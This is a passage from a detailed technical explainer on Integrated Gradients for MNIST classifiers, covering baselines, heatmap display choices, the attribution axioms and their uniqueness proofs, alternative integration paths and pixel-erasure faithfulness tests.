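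The article also gives the best defence of assigning no credit to features that match the baseline, which is that the baseline represents missing features and these should get no credit. The method in the medical paper, which looks for a healthy version of the same scan, depends on this property to keep healthy tissue out of the heatmap. On this view, the blood sugar example shows only that 0 is a bad way to represent an unknown level.

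The defence is right about the method, but it leaves MNIST users with a practical problem. Ancona and colleagues point out that a baseline has to be a valid input, so the network cannot distinguish a pixel that happens to have the baseline value from one that stands for missing information. On MNIST, black is the colour of both the empty margin and the gap at the top of a 4. With a black baseline, the gap gets zero attribution, which is correct for a comparison with a blank image but is not evidence that the network ignored the gap. Testing whether the gap counted against a 9 requires a baseline with ink there, such as a white image or an actual 9.

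## How should the heatmap be read?

A heatmap turns 784 signed attributions into colours, and the same attributions can look like strong evidence or almost nothing depending on the code that draws them. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, call the step from values to colours "surprisingly nuanced".

### From numbers to colours

A heatmap can show the sign of each attribution or only its size. Smilkov and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the images. MNIST strokes are always white, so a positive gradient means that more ink there would support the digit, and the sign is worth keeping. In photographs, a ball may be darker or lighter than its background, which flips the sign of the gradient, and Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also plots absolute values for photographs.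 But absolute values, as in saliency maps, make evidence for a class look the same as evidence against it.

Signed values need a colour scale centred on zero. Seldon's notebook uses a scale that runs from pink through white to green, and sets its ends to plus and minus the largest absolute attribution, so white means zero. Otherwise, the plotting library would set the ends to the smallest and largest values. If the attributions ran from −0.02 to 0.10 (invented numbers), white would then fall at 0.04 and the empty margin would turn pink, as if it counted against the digit. *GeoXplain* (2026), a viewer for heatmaps of weather models, centres signed data on zero by default.

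The notebook also uses one colour scale for all three digits. With a separate scale for each image, the largest attribution always gets the darkest colour, even if it is tiny. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends fixing the scale over a whole set of images. A shared scale can still mislead when digits have different numbers of pixels. If a rise of 0.90 were spread evenly over each digit's pixels, the 50 pixels of a thin 1 would get 0.018 each and the 150 pixels of a thick 0 would get 0.006 each. The 1 would look three times as strong, although the totals are equal.

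Besides the signed map, the notebook draws the positive and negative attributions in separate panels. This helps when positive and negative pixels alternate, because they blur into white when the signed map is small. But the positive panel alone can exaggerate the effect, since its attributions may add up to more than the change in the score. The code also clips the panels' values at 1 and −1. That rarely matters for a probability, but a logit's attributions can be larger, and the panels would then differ from the signed map.

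A few pixels often have much larger values than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues warn that these outliers can leave the rest of a map almost entirely black. They cap the values at the 99th percentile, as does *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. For a single MNIST digit, the eight largest of the 784 values then get the same colour. If only 100 pixels contain ink and the baseline is black, those eight are 8% of the pixels that can have nonzero attributions. The cap makes the rest of the stroke visible, but it can hide that one pixel has ten times the attribution of its neighbours. Tětková and colleagues combine the cap with a shared scale by taking the 99th percentile over the whole set of images.

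Laying a half-transparent heatmap over the digit can make the digit look like part of the attribution. If every attribution is zero, the heatmap is plain white, but the blend is mid-grey over the black background and white over the strokes, so the digit still appears. Drawing the digit beside the heatmap, as the notebook does, or adding only its outline avoids this.

Better colours may not help much if people cannot use the heatmap for their task. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked 455 online workers to judge from heatmaps whether an image classifier's predictions were correct. The workers were right 51.4% of the time, about the rate of guessing, yet their average confidence was 73%. The paper reports no significant difference in accuracy between three colour maps, although the tests it prints compare people with and without impaired vision. The study didn't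 use Integrated Gradients, and it could not show whether the workers misread the heatmaps or the heatmaps lacked the necessary information.

### The formula draws the digit

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − x'ᵢ. With a black baseline, this factor equals the pixel's own value, so the digit's shape appears in the heatmap for any network whose gradients along the strokes are not close to zero. The table shows two invented networks and a row of four pixels with a stroke in the middle.

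| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Network A, average gradient | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Network A, attribution | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Network B, average gradient | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Network B, attribution | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The two networks' attributions differ in sign at every pixel, but in absolute value both heatmaps show a stroke two pixels wide. Neither heatmap shows that network A responds most strongly to pixel 4.

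In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this effect by multiplying a fixed image by different sets of random numbers in place of gradients. They concluded that the image dominates the product, especially when most of its pixels are zero, as in MNIST. For a linear model with random weights, Integrated Gradients returns a noisy copy of the input. They found a similar effect in full networks with randomized weights.

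Researchers disagree about whether to multiply by the input. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) argues against it because it "artificially enhances the visualization". Smilkov and colleagues think it makes sense when the heatmap is meant to show contributions to the total score, and they publish their maps both with and without it. Without the multiplication, the values no longer add up to the change in the score.

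The software has already computed the average gradients, so drawing them as a second picture takes no further computation. For the four-pixel network, that picture would show the black fourth pixel most prominently, although its attribution is zero.

### What each pattern supports

The table assumes a black baseline, signed colours and an accurately computed integral, except where it says otherwise.

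| Pattern in the heatmap | What may be concluded | What may not be concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Positive stroke pixels | As the digit brightened along the path, these pixels raised the target score | Erasing one of them would lower the score by its attribution |
| Negative stroke pixels | As the digit brightened, these pixels held the score down | Erasing them would raise the score, or the network misread them |
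| Zero background | These pixels have the same value as the baseline | The network ignores them |
| Scattered speckle | Neighbouring pixels had different average gradients, or the integral is inaccurate | Every dot matters by itself, or all the dots are meaningless |
| A heatmap that looks just like the digit | The strokes differ from the baseline and the score responded to them | The network recognises the digit as a person does |

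Speckle is the hardest pattern to interpret. Smilkov and colleagues leave open whether it reflects how a network makes its decision. It may instead come from sharp fluctuations in the gradient, which they found at a single pixel when they changed a photograph too slightly for anyone to see. Averaging the maps of about 50 noisy copies of an image removed much of the speckle, and the same method works with Integrated Gradients. They judged the improvement by eye, so a smoother heatmap is not necessarily more accurate. Before interpreting speckle, it is worth doubling the number of integration steps to see whether it remains.

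A heatmap that shows a clean digit can mislead even more than a speckled one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network trained on an altered MNIST, in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the label. The corner has the value 255 × y/9 for digit y, so it is black for a 0 and white for a 9. The network was more than 99% accurate, and removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that it relied heavily on the patch. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, while a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced a neat outline of the digit.

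People who looked only for a plausible digit in the heatmap would have preferred the edge detector. A black baseline would also fail on some of these images. The corner is black in every 0, so it would get zero attribution, even though it encodes the label there too.

### Equal attributions, different effects

An attribution is not the amount by which the score would fall without that pixel. Two small functions of two pixels show why:

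f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ and h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁ · x₂.

When two pixels are each fully black or fully white, f is 1 only if both are white, and h is 1 if at least one is white. A digit network could contain something like f if it needs two strokes together, and something like h if either stroke is enough.

For the input (1, 1) and a black baseline, both pixels equal α along the path. The gradient of f with respect to x₁ is x₂ = α, which averages 0.5 as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient of h with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂ = 1 − α, which also averages 0.5. Both functions are symmetric in the two pixels, so every attribution is 0.5 and the two heatmaps are identical.

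| Function | Score at (1, 1) | Attribution of each pixel | Score after blackening one pixel | Gradient at (1, 1) for each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ · x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| h = x₁ + x₂ − x₁ · x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Blackening one pixel lowers the score by 1 in f and by 0 in h, although the pixel's attribution is 0.5 in both. Completeness guarantees only that blackening both pixels together lowers the score by the sum of their attributions, which is 1 in both cases.

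The score along the path does distinguish the two functions. Halfway, f has reached 0.25 and h has reached 0.75. Plotting this curve beside a digit's heatmap takes little extra computation, because the network already computes the score at every step. Pixel-removal tests on real digits measure the effect of erasing pixels, which the heatmap also doesn't show.

Sarpong and Commey list misreadings of attributions that they found in published applied papers. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. In the table, lowering a pixel by one unit changes the score by 1 or 0, never by 0.5. Another is that a feature with a larger attribution matters more to the underlying phenomenon, such as what makes a 7 a 7. An attribution concerns only one network's score for one image.

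### One digit, ten heatmaps

A heatmap for the predicted digit doesn't show how the same pixels affected the other nine scores. In *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, Lelièvre and Chen (2024) computed a heatmap for each of the ten scores, which are probabilities. Their network has two convolutional and five dense layers and classifies more than 99% of digits correctly. For each heatmap, they averaged the attributions from 32 baselines, which were random images from the dataset, using 32 steps per baseline. This takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 gradients, about 20 times as many as in Seldon's notebook.

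For images of a 4, the heatmap of the score for 4 had strong positive attributions in the gap between the two upper branches, where there is no ink. This is possible because some of the baseline images have ink there. The position of the highlighted area varied between handwritten 4s.

The heatmaps for the wrong digits were mostly negative, largely because of what their attributions must sum to. When the network confidently recognises a 4 and the baselines are drawn from the dataset, the attributions sum to about 0.9 for the 4 score and about −0.1 for each of the other nine scores. A mostly negative heatmap for the digit 8 therefore does not mean that the network found specific features that rule out an 8. The location of the negative attributions is more informative than their sign, especially if one wrong digit's heatmap differs clearly from the others.

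### A summary of the whole dataset

Lelièvre and Chen wanted to know how the network recognises a digit in general, which is hard to see from thousands of separate heatmaps. Their method, Integrated Gradient Correlation, combines the attributions from all images into one map per digit. The value at pixel j is

IGCⱼ = E[aⱼ × (y − μ)] / (σ_p × σ_y),

where E is the average over all images and aⱼ is the pixel's attribution to the probability of the chosen digit, say 0. The label y is 1 if the image is a 0 and 0 otherwise, and μ is the average of y. The standard deviations of the predicted probability and the label are σ_p and σ_y. Summed over all pixels, the map gives the correlation between the predicted probabilities and the labels, which is close to 1 for an accurate network.

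For an accurate network, the value at a pixel is roughly its average attribution in images of a 0 minus its average attribution in all other images. If a tenth of the images are zeros, y − μ is 0.9 for a 0 and −0.1 for any other digit. Weighting each group by its share of the images gives both a factor of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, with opposite signs. Because σ_p × σ_y is also about 0.09, the factors cancel and leave the difference between the two averages.

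This explains how an empty place can become important. Suppose ink in the centre makes a 0 less likely. The empty centre of a 0 then gets a positive attribution when the baseline has ink there, while ink in the centre of other digits gets a negative attribution to the score for 0. If these attributions averaged 0.008 and −0.004 (invented numbers), the map would show 0.012 at the centre.

In the maps, high values mostly followed the average shape of each digit, but some important areas lay outside the strokes, such as the centre of the 0 and the inside of the angle of the 7. Ancona and colleagues also saw the centre of a 0 highlighted when they used a mid-grey baseline. With a black baseline, the centre would get zero attribution in images of a 0, but ink there in images of other digits could still make it show up in the summary.

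Lelièvre and Chen also outlined the pixels that are likely to differ between a digit and the other classes. Many but not all of the highest values lay in these areas. They infer that the network combines information from several pixels in ways that go beyond a naive solution. That may well be true, but the maps do not prove it, because even a model that only adds up weighted pixels can give weight to pixels outside those areas.

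The overall patterns persisted when Lelièvre and Chen changed the network. A network without convolutional layers gave slightly sharper local changes, and replacing Mish, the smooth activation function in their main network, with ReLU produced checkerboard patterns. Some of the fine texture in a heatmap of a ReLU network, such as Seldon's, may therefore be due more to the type of network than to the digit.

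The summary works because MNIST digits are centred, so a pixel has roughly the same role in every image of a 7. Lelièvre and Chen say the same summary would be pointless for photographs of cats, which can appear anywhere in the frame. Even on MNIST, it describes a typical digit and can miss what is unusual about a particular one.

### What to report beside a heatmap

Readers can interpret a heatmap only if they know how it was made. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies, which they say is not an agreed standard. The table applies the checklist to a digit heatmap and compares the items with what Seldon's notebook provides.

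| Item | What to report for a digit | Seldon's notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and score | The network, its training data, and the logit, probability or gap explained | The code shows a probability for the predicted digit |
| 2. Features and display | Single pixels or groups; signs, colour scale, cap and smoothing | Signed pixels, one scale for three digits, with a colour bar |
| 3. Baseline | The image or set of images | Black |
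| 4. Meaning of absence | What replaces a missing pixel | Black, by the choice of baseline |
| 5. Path and steps | The path and the number of steps | Straight line, 50 steps |
| 6. Guarantees | Which properties hold, such as completeness | Not stated |
| 7. Approximation | The error, and any random choices | Error computed but not printed |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether the heatmap changes with scrambled weights or training labels | None |
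| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each | None |
| 10. Known failure modes | Those that apply to this network and baseline | A note that black areas always get zero |

The display details in item 2 are easy to forget. When Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for an invented use of Integrated Gradients on photographs, they write under item 2 only that the attribution is at pixel level. They don't say whether the picture shows signed or absolute values, or whether it has a cap, although the item requires both.

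The checklist does not explicitly include the target score at the digit and at the baseline, but readers need both to know the total that the attributions divide among the pixels. A two-line caption for a single digit could cover most of the essentials, as in this example with invented numbers: "Integrated Gradients for the softmax probability of a 7 (0.98 at the digit, 0.08 at the black baseline); 50 Gauss–Legendre steps, completeness gap −0.01; signed attributions, colour limits ±0.03, no cap."

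## Why a straight path, and do the axioms require it?

Integrated Gradients brightens all the pixels of a digit together, in proportion to their final values. Many other paths lead from a black image to the digit, and they can divide the same score differently. Completeness does not determine which path to use, because the chain-rule proof works for every smooth path.

### One score, many divisions

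Suppose the score is F = x₁ · x₂, the baseline is black (0), and both pixels are white (1) in the input. The gradient is x₂ for pixel 1 and x₁ for pixel 2. If pixel 1 brightens first, its gradient stays at zero because pixel 2 is still black, so it gets no credit. Pixel 2 then brightens with a gradient of 1 and gets all the credit. Brightening the pixels in the opposite order gives all the credit to pixel 1.

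| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Attribution of pixel 1 | Attribution of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 first, then pixel 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Pixel 2 first, then pixel 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Curve x₂ = x₁² | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Lerma and Lucas illustrate this by drawing the path in a square, with pixel 1 on the horizontal axis and pixel 2 on the vertical axis. Pixel 1's attribution is the area under the path, pixel 2's is the area above it, and the two always add up to 1.

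Sundararajan and colleagues call every method of this kind a path method. If γ(α) is the image at point α of the path, the attribution of pixel i is

∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α)) / ∂xᵢ × γᵢ'(α) dα,

where γᵢ'(α) is the rate at which the pixel's value changes. On the straight line this rate is always xᵢ − x'ᵢ, which gives the formula for Integrated Gradients.

### The axioms of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could show which attribution is right. Every test they could think of could not separate three sources of error: unnatural test images, flaws in the network and flaws in the attribution method. They therefore listed properties, called axioms, that an attribution method should have.

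| Axiom | Requirement | Example with pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution | One white pixel on a black image changes the score, so it must get credit |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that the function does not depend on gets zero | If a network ignores the top row, ink in that row gets zero |
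| Implementation invariance | Networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions | Reordering a layer's filters, and the connections to match, does not change the heatmap |
| Linearity | The attributions of a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of their attributions | The heatmap of z(9) − z(4) is the heatmap of z(9) minus that of z(4) |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to the change in the score | A rise of 0.90 equals the sum of all 784 attributions |
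| Symmetry | Features that the function treats interchangeably, with equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal attributions | If two white pixels affect the score only through their sum, they get the same credit |

Gradients break sensitivity (a), as the flat part of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) showed. Sundararajan and colleagues find the same fault in deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two methods that change the backward pass so that a ReLU does not pass back a negative signal. Their example is the small network

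f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

When x₁ is 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0. But both methods give x₂ an attribution of zero, because the signal backpropagated to ReLU(x₂) is always negative.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid this problem but break implementation invariance. DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each ReLU with a ratio, the change in its output divided by the change in its input between baseline and input. These ratios depend on how the network arranges its calculation. The function f has the same value everywhere as

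g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of zeros, both networks output 1. In f, the input of the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is 0.5. In g, this ratio is 2/3 for the inner ReLU of x₁ and 1 for the outer ReLU. The table can be calculated by hand from these ratios.

| Method | Attributions in f | Attributions in g |
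|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

Two training runs can produce the same function with different weights, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for attributions to differ as a result. The implementation invariance axiom covers only the output being explained, so networks with the same probabilities may still have different logit heatmaps.

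### From sharing costs to sharing scores

The straight-line formula is older than deep learning. Economists use it to divide the cost of a joint project among its customers, in a method named after Aumann and Shapley's 1974 book. Each customer pays their demand multiplied by its average marginal cost as all demands grow in proportion from zero. Sarpong and Commey write out both formulas to show that replacing demands with pixel values and cost with the network's score gives Integrated Gradients.

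Sundararajan and colleagues also took a uniqueness theorem from the cost-sharing literature, Friedman's 2004 characterisation of the rules that satisfy completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b). From this they concluded that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy these three axioms and implementation invariance. They also argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Together, these claims would make Integrated Gradients the only method that satisfies the axioms and preserves symmetry, but neither claim is true as stated.

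### Why the uniqueness proof failed

Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem concerns cost functions that are zero at zero demand, have no kinks and never fall when demand grows, so no customer gets a negative share. A network's score can fall as a pixel brightens, and attributions can be negative.

This allows paths that overshoot and come back. Let the score again be x₁ · x₂, with a black baseline and the input (1, 0.5). Suppose the path raises pixel 2 to 1, then raises pixel 1 to 1, and finally lowers pixel 2 to 0.5. Pixel 1 gets 1 and pixel 2 gets −0.5, which add up to the score of 0.5. This method satisfies all four axioms, yet it gives a negative attribution to a pixel that can only raise the score. An average of paths that move each pixel in only one direction could not give that pixel a negative attribution.

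If a path changes a pixel and then restores it, that pixel can get credit even though it has the same value in the baseline and the input. Completeness then no longer guarantees sensitivity (a).

Lundstrom and colleagues fix the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving from the baseline towards the input never lowers the score. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are averages over one-directional paths, and Integrated Gradients is only one of many such methods.

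Lerma and Lucas object to the argument that symmetry requires a straight path. The symmetry axiom restricts the path only when two pixels have the same baseline value and the same input value. All fully white pixels in a digit must therefore brighten together, but the grey pixels at the edge of a stroke can brighten on a different schedule.

Their counterexample adds a bend that disappears when the two pixels match. For a black baseline and the input (1, 0.5), it gives

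γ₁(t) = t + 0.25 t(t − 1) and γ₂(t) = 0.5 t + 0.25 t(t − 1).

For the score x₁ · x₂, this path gives attributions of 0.229 and 0.271, whereas the straight line gives 0.25 each. Lerma and Lucas admit that the path is artificial and see no reason to prefer it. They recommend the straight line because it is simple, not because the axioms require it.

### Four ways to single out the straight line

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four replacement theorems, each with its own axioms.

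| Among these methods | These axioms leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| One-directional path methods | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, for smooth functions | A rule for products of powers, and continuity |

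Affine scale invariance means that changing a pixel's units must not change its attribution, which closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. For the input (1, 0.5), halving the unit of pixel 2 turns the input into (1, 1), where symmetry forces both pixels to rise together. In the original units, pixel 2 is then always half as bright as pixel 1, so the path is a straight line. The axiom also requires attributions to stay the same when MNIST images are stored from −1 to 1, provided that the baseline is converted too.

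If the score depends only on the total amount of ink and the baseline is black, proportionality requires the pixels to share the credit in proportion to their brightness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this requirement makes more sense for investors pooling money than for machine learning.

Under symmetric monotonicity, if the score responds to pixel 1 at least as strongly as to pixel 2 everywhere between the baseline and the input, pixel 1 must get at least as much credit per unit of change in brightness. A pixel that does not change gets zero credit. For ReLU networks, the theorem requires either a version of this axiom that allows for kinks or the additional axiom of non-decreasing positivity.

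The rule for powers splits credit among pixels in proportion to their exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ and a black baseline, pixel 1 gets 100/101 of the score and pixel 2 gets 1/101. Continuity then extends the rule from such products to every function that its Taylor series can approximate. The rule covers ReLU networks only through the softplus smoothing described earlier.

The straight line is therefore unique only if we accept one of these stronger lists of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single attribution method is best, and suggest using the additional axioms to decide when Integrated Gradients is the right choice.

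### The Shapley alternative

The best-known alternative that averages over paths is the Shapley value, also from game theory. It switches the pixels from their baseline values to their final values one at a time, records how much the score changes at each switch, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), it averages the first two rows of the path table, which gives 0.5 each, the same as the straight line.

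Integrated Gradients and Shapley's rule give different attributions for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Along the straight line, x₁ is the smaller value, so only x₁ affects the score and Integrated Gradients gives it the full credit of 1. Shapley's rule switches the inputs from 0 to their final values one at a time and averages over both orders. In either order, the score stays at 0 after the first switch and rises to 1 after the second, so each input gets 0.5.

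Integrated Gradients credits the input that limits the score all along the path, while the Shapley value reflects that neither input raises the score on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective" and acknowledge that the Shapley value also satisfies their axioms if averages over several paths are allowed.

Their practical objection is the amount of computation. One order takes about 784 runs of the network for an MNIST digit, so even 100 randomly chosen orders need about 78,400 runs, compared with 50 gradients in Seldon's notebook. They also suspect that images combining parts of the input and the baseline could cause artefacts because the network has seen nothing like them. This is a weak argument for the straight line on MNIST, because the very faint digits along that line are unusual images too.

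### What an attribution cannot provide

Adding axioms does not produce a method that is good for everything. Sarpong and Commey report that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no feature-attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. Sarpong and Commey conclude that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, and that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

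Two networks can have the same attributions and still respond differently to an edit, as the previous section showed. A hand calculation shows that completeness can cause this. Take two networks with a single pixel,

F(x) = x and G(x) = 3x − 2x².

Both scores are 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one, so every complete method gives the pixel an attribution of 1 in both networks, whatever path it uses. But dimming the pixel from 1 to 0.9 lowers F to 0.9 and raises G to 1.08, a difference these attributions cannot show.

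Despite this limit, we can learn directly how each network responds by running it on the dimmed pixel or by computing its gradient at the input, although the gradient violates completeness.

### Where the speckle comes from

Most work on other paths aims to reduce speckle rather than to satisfy more axioms. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues traced part of the speckle to stretches of the straight line where the score hardly changes. In one photograph, the score was almost flat for α above 0.3, but the gradients there were still large and pointed in directions other than that of the path.

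Suppose, with invented numbers, that on this flat stretch one pixel has a gradient of 5 and another a gradient of −5, and that both end up white. The score does not change, but the pixels receive attributions of 3.5 and −3.5, since the stretch covers 0.7 of the path. Completeness holds because the two attributions cancel. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different steps tend to be correlated, so each pixel's contributions build up. The contributions would largely cancel if the gradients changed direction at random from step to step.

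**Guided Integrated Gradients** chooses the path while moving along it. At each step, it finds the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute gradients and moves only those towards their final values. It moves pixels with large gradients later because their gradients may have shrunk by then. The path can end up far from the straight line, so an optional setting forces it back to the line at evenly spaced points, called anchors.

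The method keeps completeness, both sensitivity axioms and implementation invariance. Linearity may fail, because the path depends on the score. The paths for z(9), z(4) and z(9) − z(4) may all differ, so subtracting the heatmap for z(4) from the one for z(9) need not give the heatmap for the difference. The steps for one image must also run in sequence, because each depends on the previous gradient.

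Choosing which pixel to change by gradient can also make the credit lopsided. For x₁ · x₂ at (1, 0.99), pixel 1 becomes slightly brighter than pixel 2 as soon as both start to move. Its gradient, x₂, is then the smaller one, so pixel 1 reaches white before pixel 2 moves any further, and pixel 2 gets nearly the whole score. At (0.99, 1), pixel 1 gets nearly the whole score instead. The straight line gives each pixel 0.495 in both cases.

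**Blur Integrated Gradients** (Xu et al., 2020) starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. As with a blurred baseline, black pixels beside a stroke can receive nonzero attributions.

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared these methods by how well the heatmaps matched objects that people had marked. Random values would score 0.5, and a perfect result would score 1. All methods that need a baseline used black.

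| Method | ImageNet photographs (Inception network) | Open Images photographs | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, no network | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

The guided path helped on photographs, but without anchors it did much worse than the straight line on retina scans. Heatmaps also score higher on the test if they stay on the object, even if the network used the background. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, beat ordinary Integrated Gradients on Open Images.

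### Coarse shapes first

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) blame the speckle on fine detail that enters too early. The straight line introduces broad shapes and fine texture at the same rate, and networks are sensitive to small, rapid variations between pixels. Their path adds the broad shapes first.

It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits the difference between the image and the baseline into layers. Each layer is a pattern of rows multiplied by a pattern of columns, and its singular value σ measures its strength. A 28 × 28 digit has at most 28 layers. Layer i begins to appear at

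sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and is complete at sᵢ + ω, where σ₁ is the largest singular value. With the paper's setting of ω = 0.4, the strongest layer grows from α = 0 to 0.4, and a layer half as strong grows from 0.3 to 0.7. Setting ω to 1 restores the straight line.

A perfectly vertical bar of even brightness has only one layer, so the method gives it the same heatmap as Integrated Gradients, but other shapes behave differently. In a 2 × 2 image with three white pixels and a black one in the lower right corner, the first layer alone would give the black pixel a brightness of 0.45, by hand calculation, and the second layer would remove it. On the actual path, where the layers overlap slightly, the black pixel rises to about 0.41 and returns to 0, while the upper left pixel rises to about 1.16, brighter than white.

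Some pixel values therefore both rise and fall along the path. A black pixel can get a nonzero attribution even with a black baseline, if its gradient differs between the rise and the fall. That might reveal the gap at the top of a 4, but a pixel equal to its baseline is no longer guaranteed zero attribution. Kim and colleagues show that the method keeps completeness, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, but they say that an optimal order of layers does not prove that a heatmap is faithful.

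They tested it by adding an image's pixels in order of attribution, then removing them in the same order, and comparing the network's performance. Higher scores are better. With ResNet18 on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients scored 0.159, the guided path 0.251, the blurred path 0.312 and the spectral path 0.342. On photographs of pets, with the same type of network, the blurred path scored higher, 0.546 to 0.521. The spectral path took about 16% longer than the straight line.

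### Changing the weights instead of the path

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* keeps the straight line but divides the score differently at each step. If the score changes by δ between two neighbouring images, pixel i gets wᵢδ, where

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / (exp(g₁²/τ) + … + exp(gₙ²/τ)).

Here gᵢ is the pixel's gradient, and the constant τ, called the temperature, sets how evenly the weights are spread. The weights sum to 1, so the attributions still add up to the change in the score.

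With gradients of 2, 1 and 0 and the paper's usual τ of 3, the weights are about 0.61, 0.23 and 0.16. A pixel that the network ignores would get 16% of the change, which breaks sensitivity (b). Squaring also removes the sign of the gradient, so a pixel that counts against the digit gets positive credit whenever the score is rising. Because the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ is missing, the black margin of an MNIST image would get credit too.

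On ImageNet, heatmaps from the new method changed about 55 times less under small input perturbations than those of the next-best method, and they matched object outlines about 28% better. On tests that depend only on pixel ranking, its average lead was 0.44%. The stability figure is hard to interpret because nearly equal weights make any heatmap stable. In the paper's tests, raising τ kept reducing the measured noise, while fidelity and localization scores peaked at a moderate τ and then fell.

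The main experiments in these three papers, including the comparisons with the blurred path, used photographs, retina scans and a benchmark of bird images rather than digits. They therefore do not show which path suits a small network that classifies white digits on a black background.

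## Do the highlighted pixels drive the prediction?

If a heatmap is faithful, changing the pixels it highlights should change the network's score. Researchers test this by erasing pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them and recording how the score changes. In the MNIST tests of this kind, which date mostly from 2017 to 2019, Integrated Gradients came first in one and third in another. Its rank depended on which pixels the researchers erased and what they replaced them with.

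### Turning an 8 into a 3

In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues tested heatmaps by erasing pixels to turn one digit into another. Their network, with two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and a softmax, classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. To turn an 8 into a 3, they subtracted each pixel's attribution for the 3 from its attribution for the 8. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the log-odds moved from the 8 towards the 3. They repeated this on 1,000 test images, using an all-zeros baseline for both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

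The two-pixel model of a 9 and a 4 shows how the test works. In the heatmap of z(9) − z(4), the stem got 0 and the closed top got 4, so the test erases only the top. The logit difference falls from 3 to −1, and the prediction changes from 9 to 4. Erasing can never turn a 4 into a 9, because that takes extra ink. The test therefore checks whether a method highlights the right strokes to remove, but not whether it highlights an important gap.

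DeepLIFT did best with a rule called RevealCancel. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input, and using 10 intervals along the path instead of 5 made little difference. Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that more intervals would not change the result. That may be true of this test, which uses the attributions only to rank pixels, but it doesn't show that 5 intervals give accurate attributions.

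RevealCancel differs from Integrated Gradients when a ReLU receives both positive and negative contributions. Take ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.3 and a black baseline. The slope is 1 along the whole path, so Integrated Gradients gives 0.9 and −0.3. RevealCancel adds the positive and negative parts in both orders and averages each part's effect. The positive part raises the output by 0.9 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes second, so it gets 0.75. The negative part has no effect if it comes first and lowers the output by 0.3 if it comes second, so it gets −0.15. Both methods' attributions sum to 0.6. When Shrikumar and colleagues replaced RevealCancel with DeepLIFT's simpler ratio rule in some layers, the results got worse.

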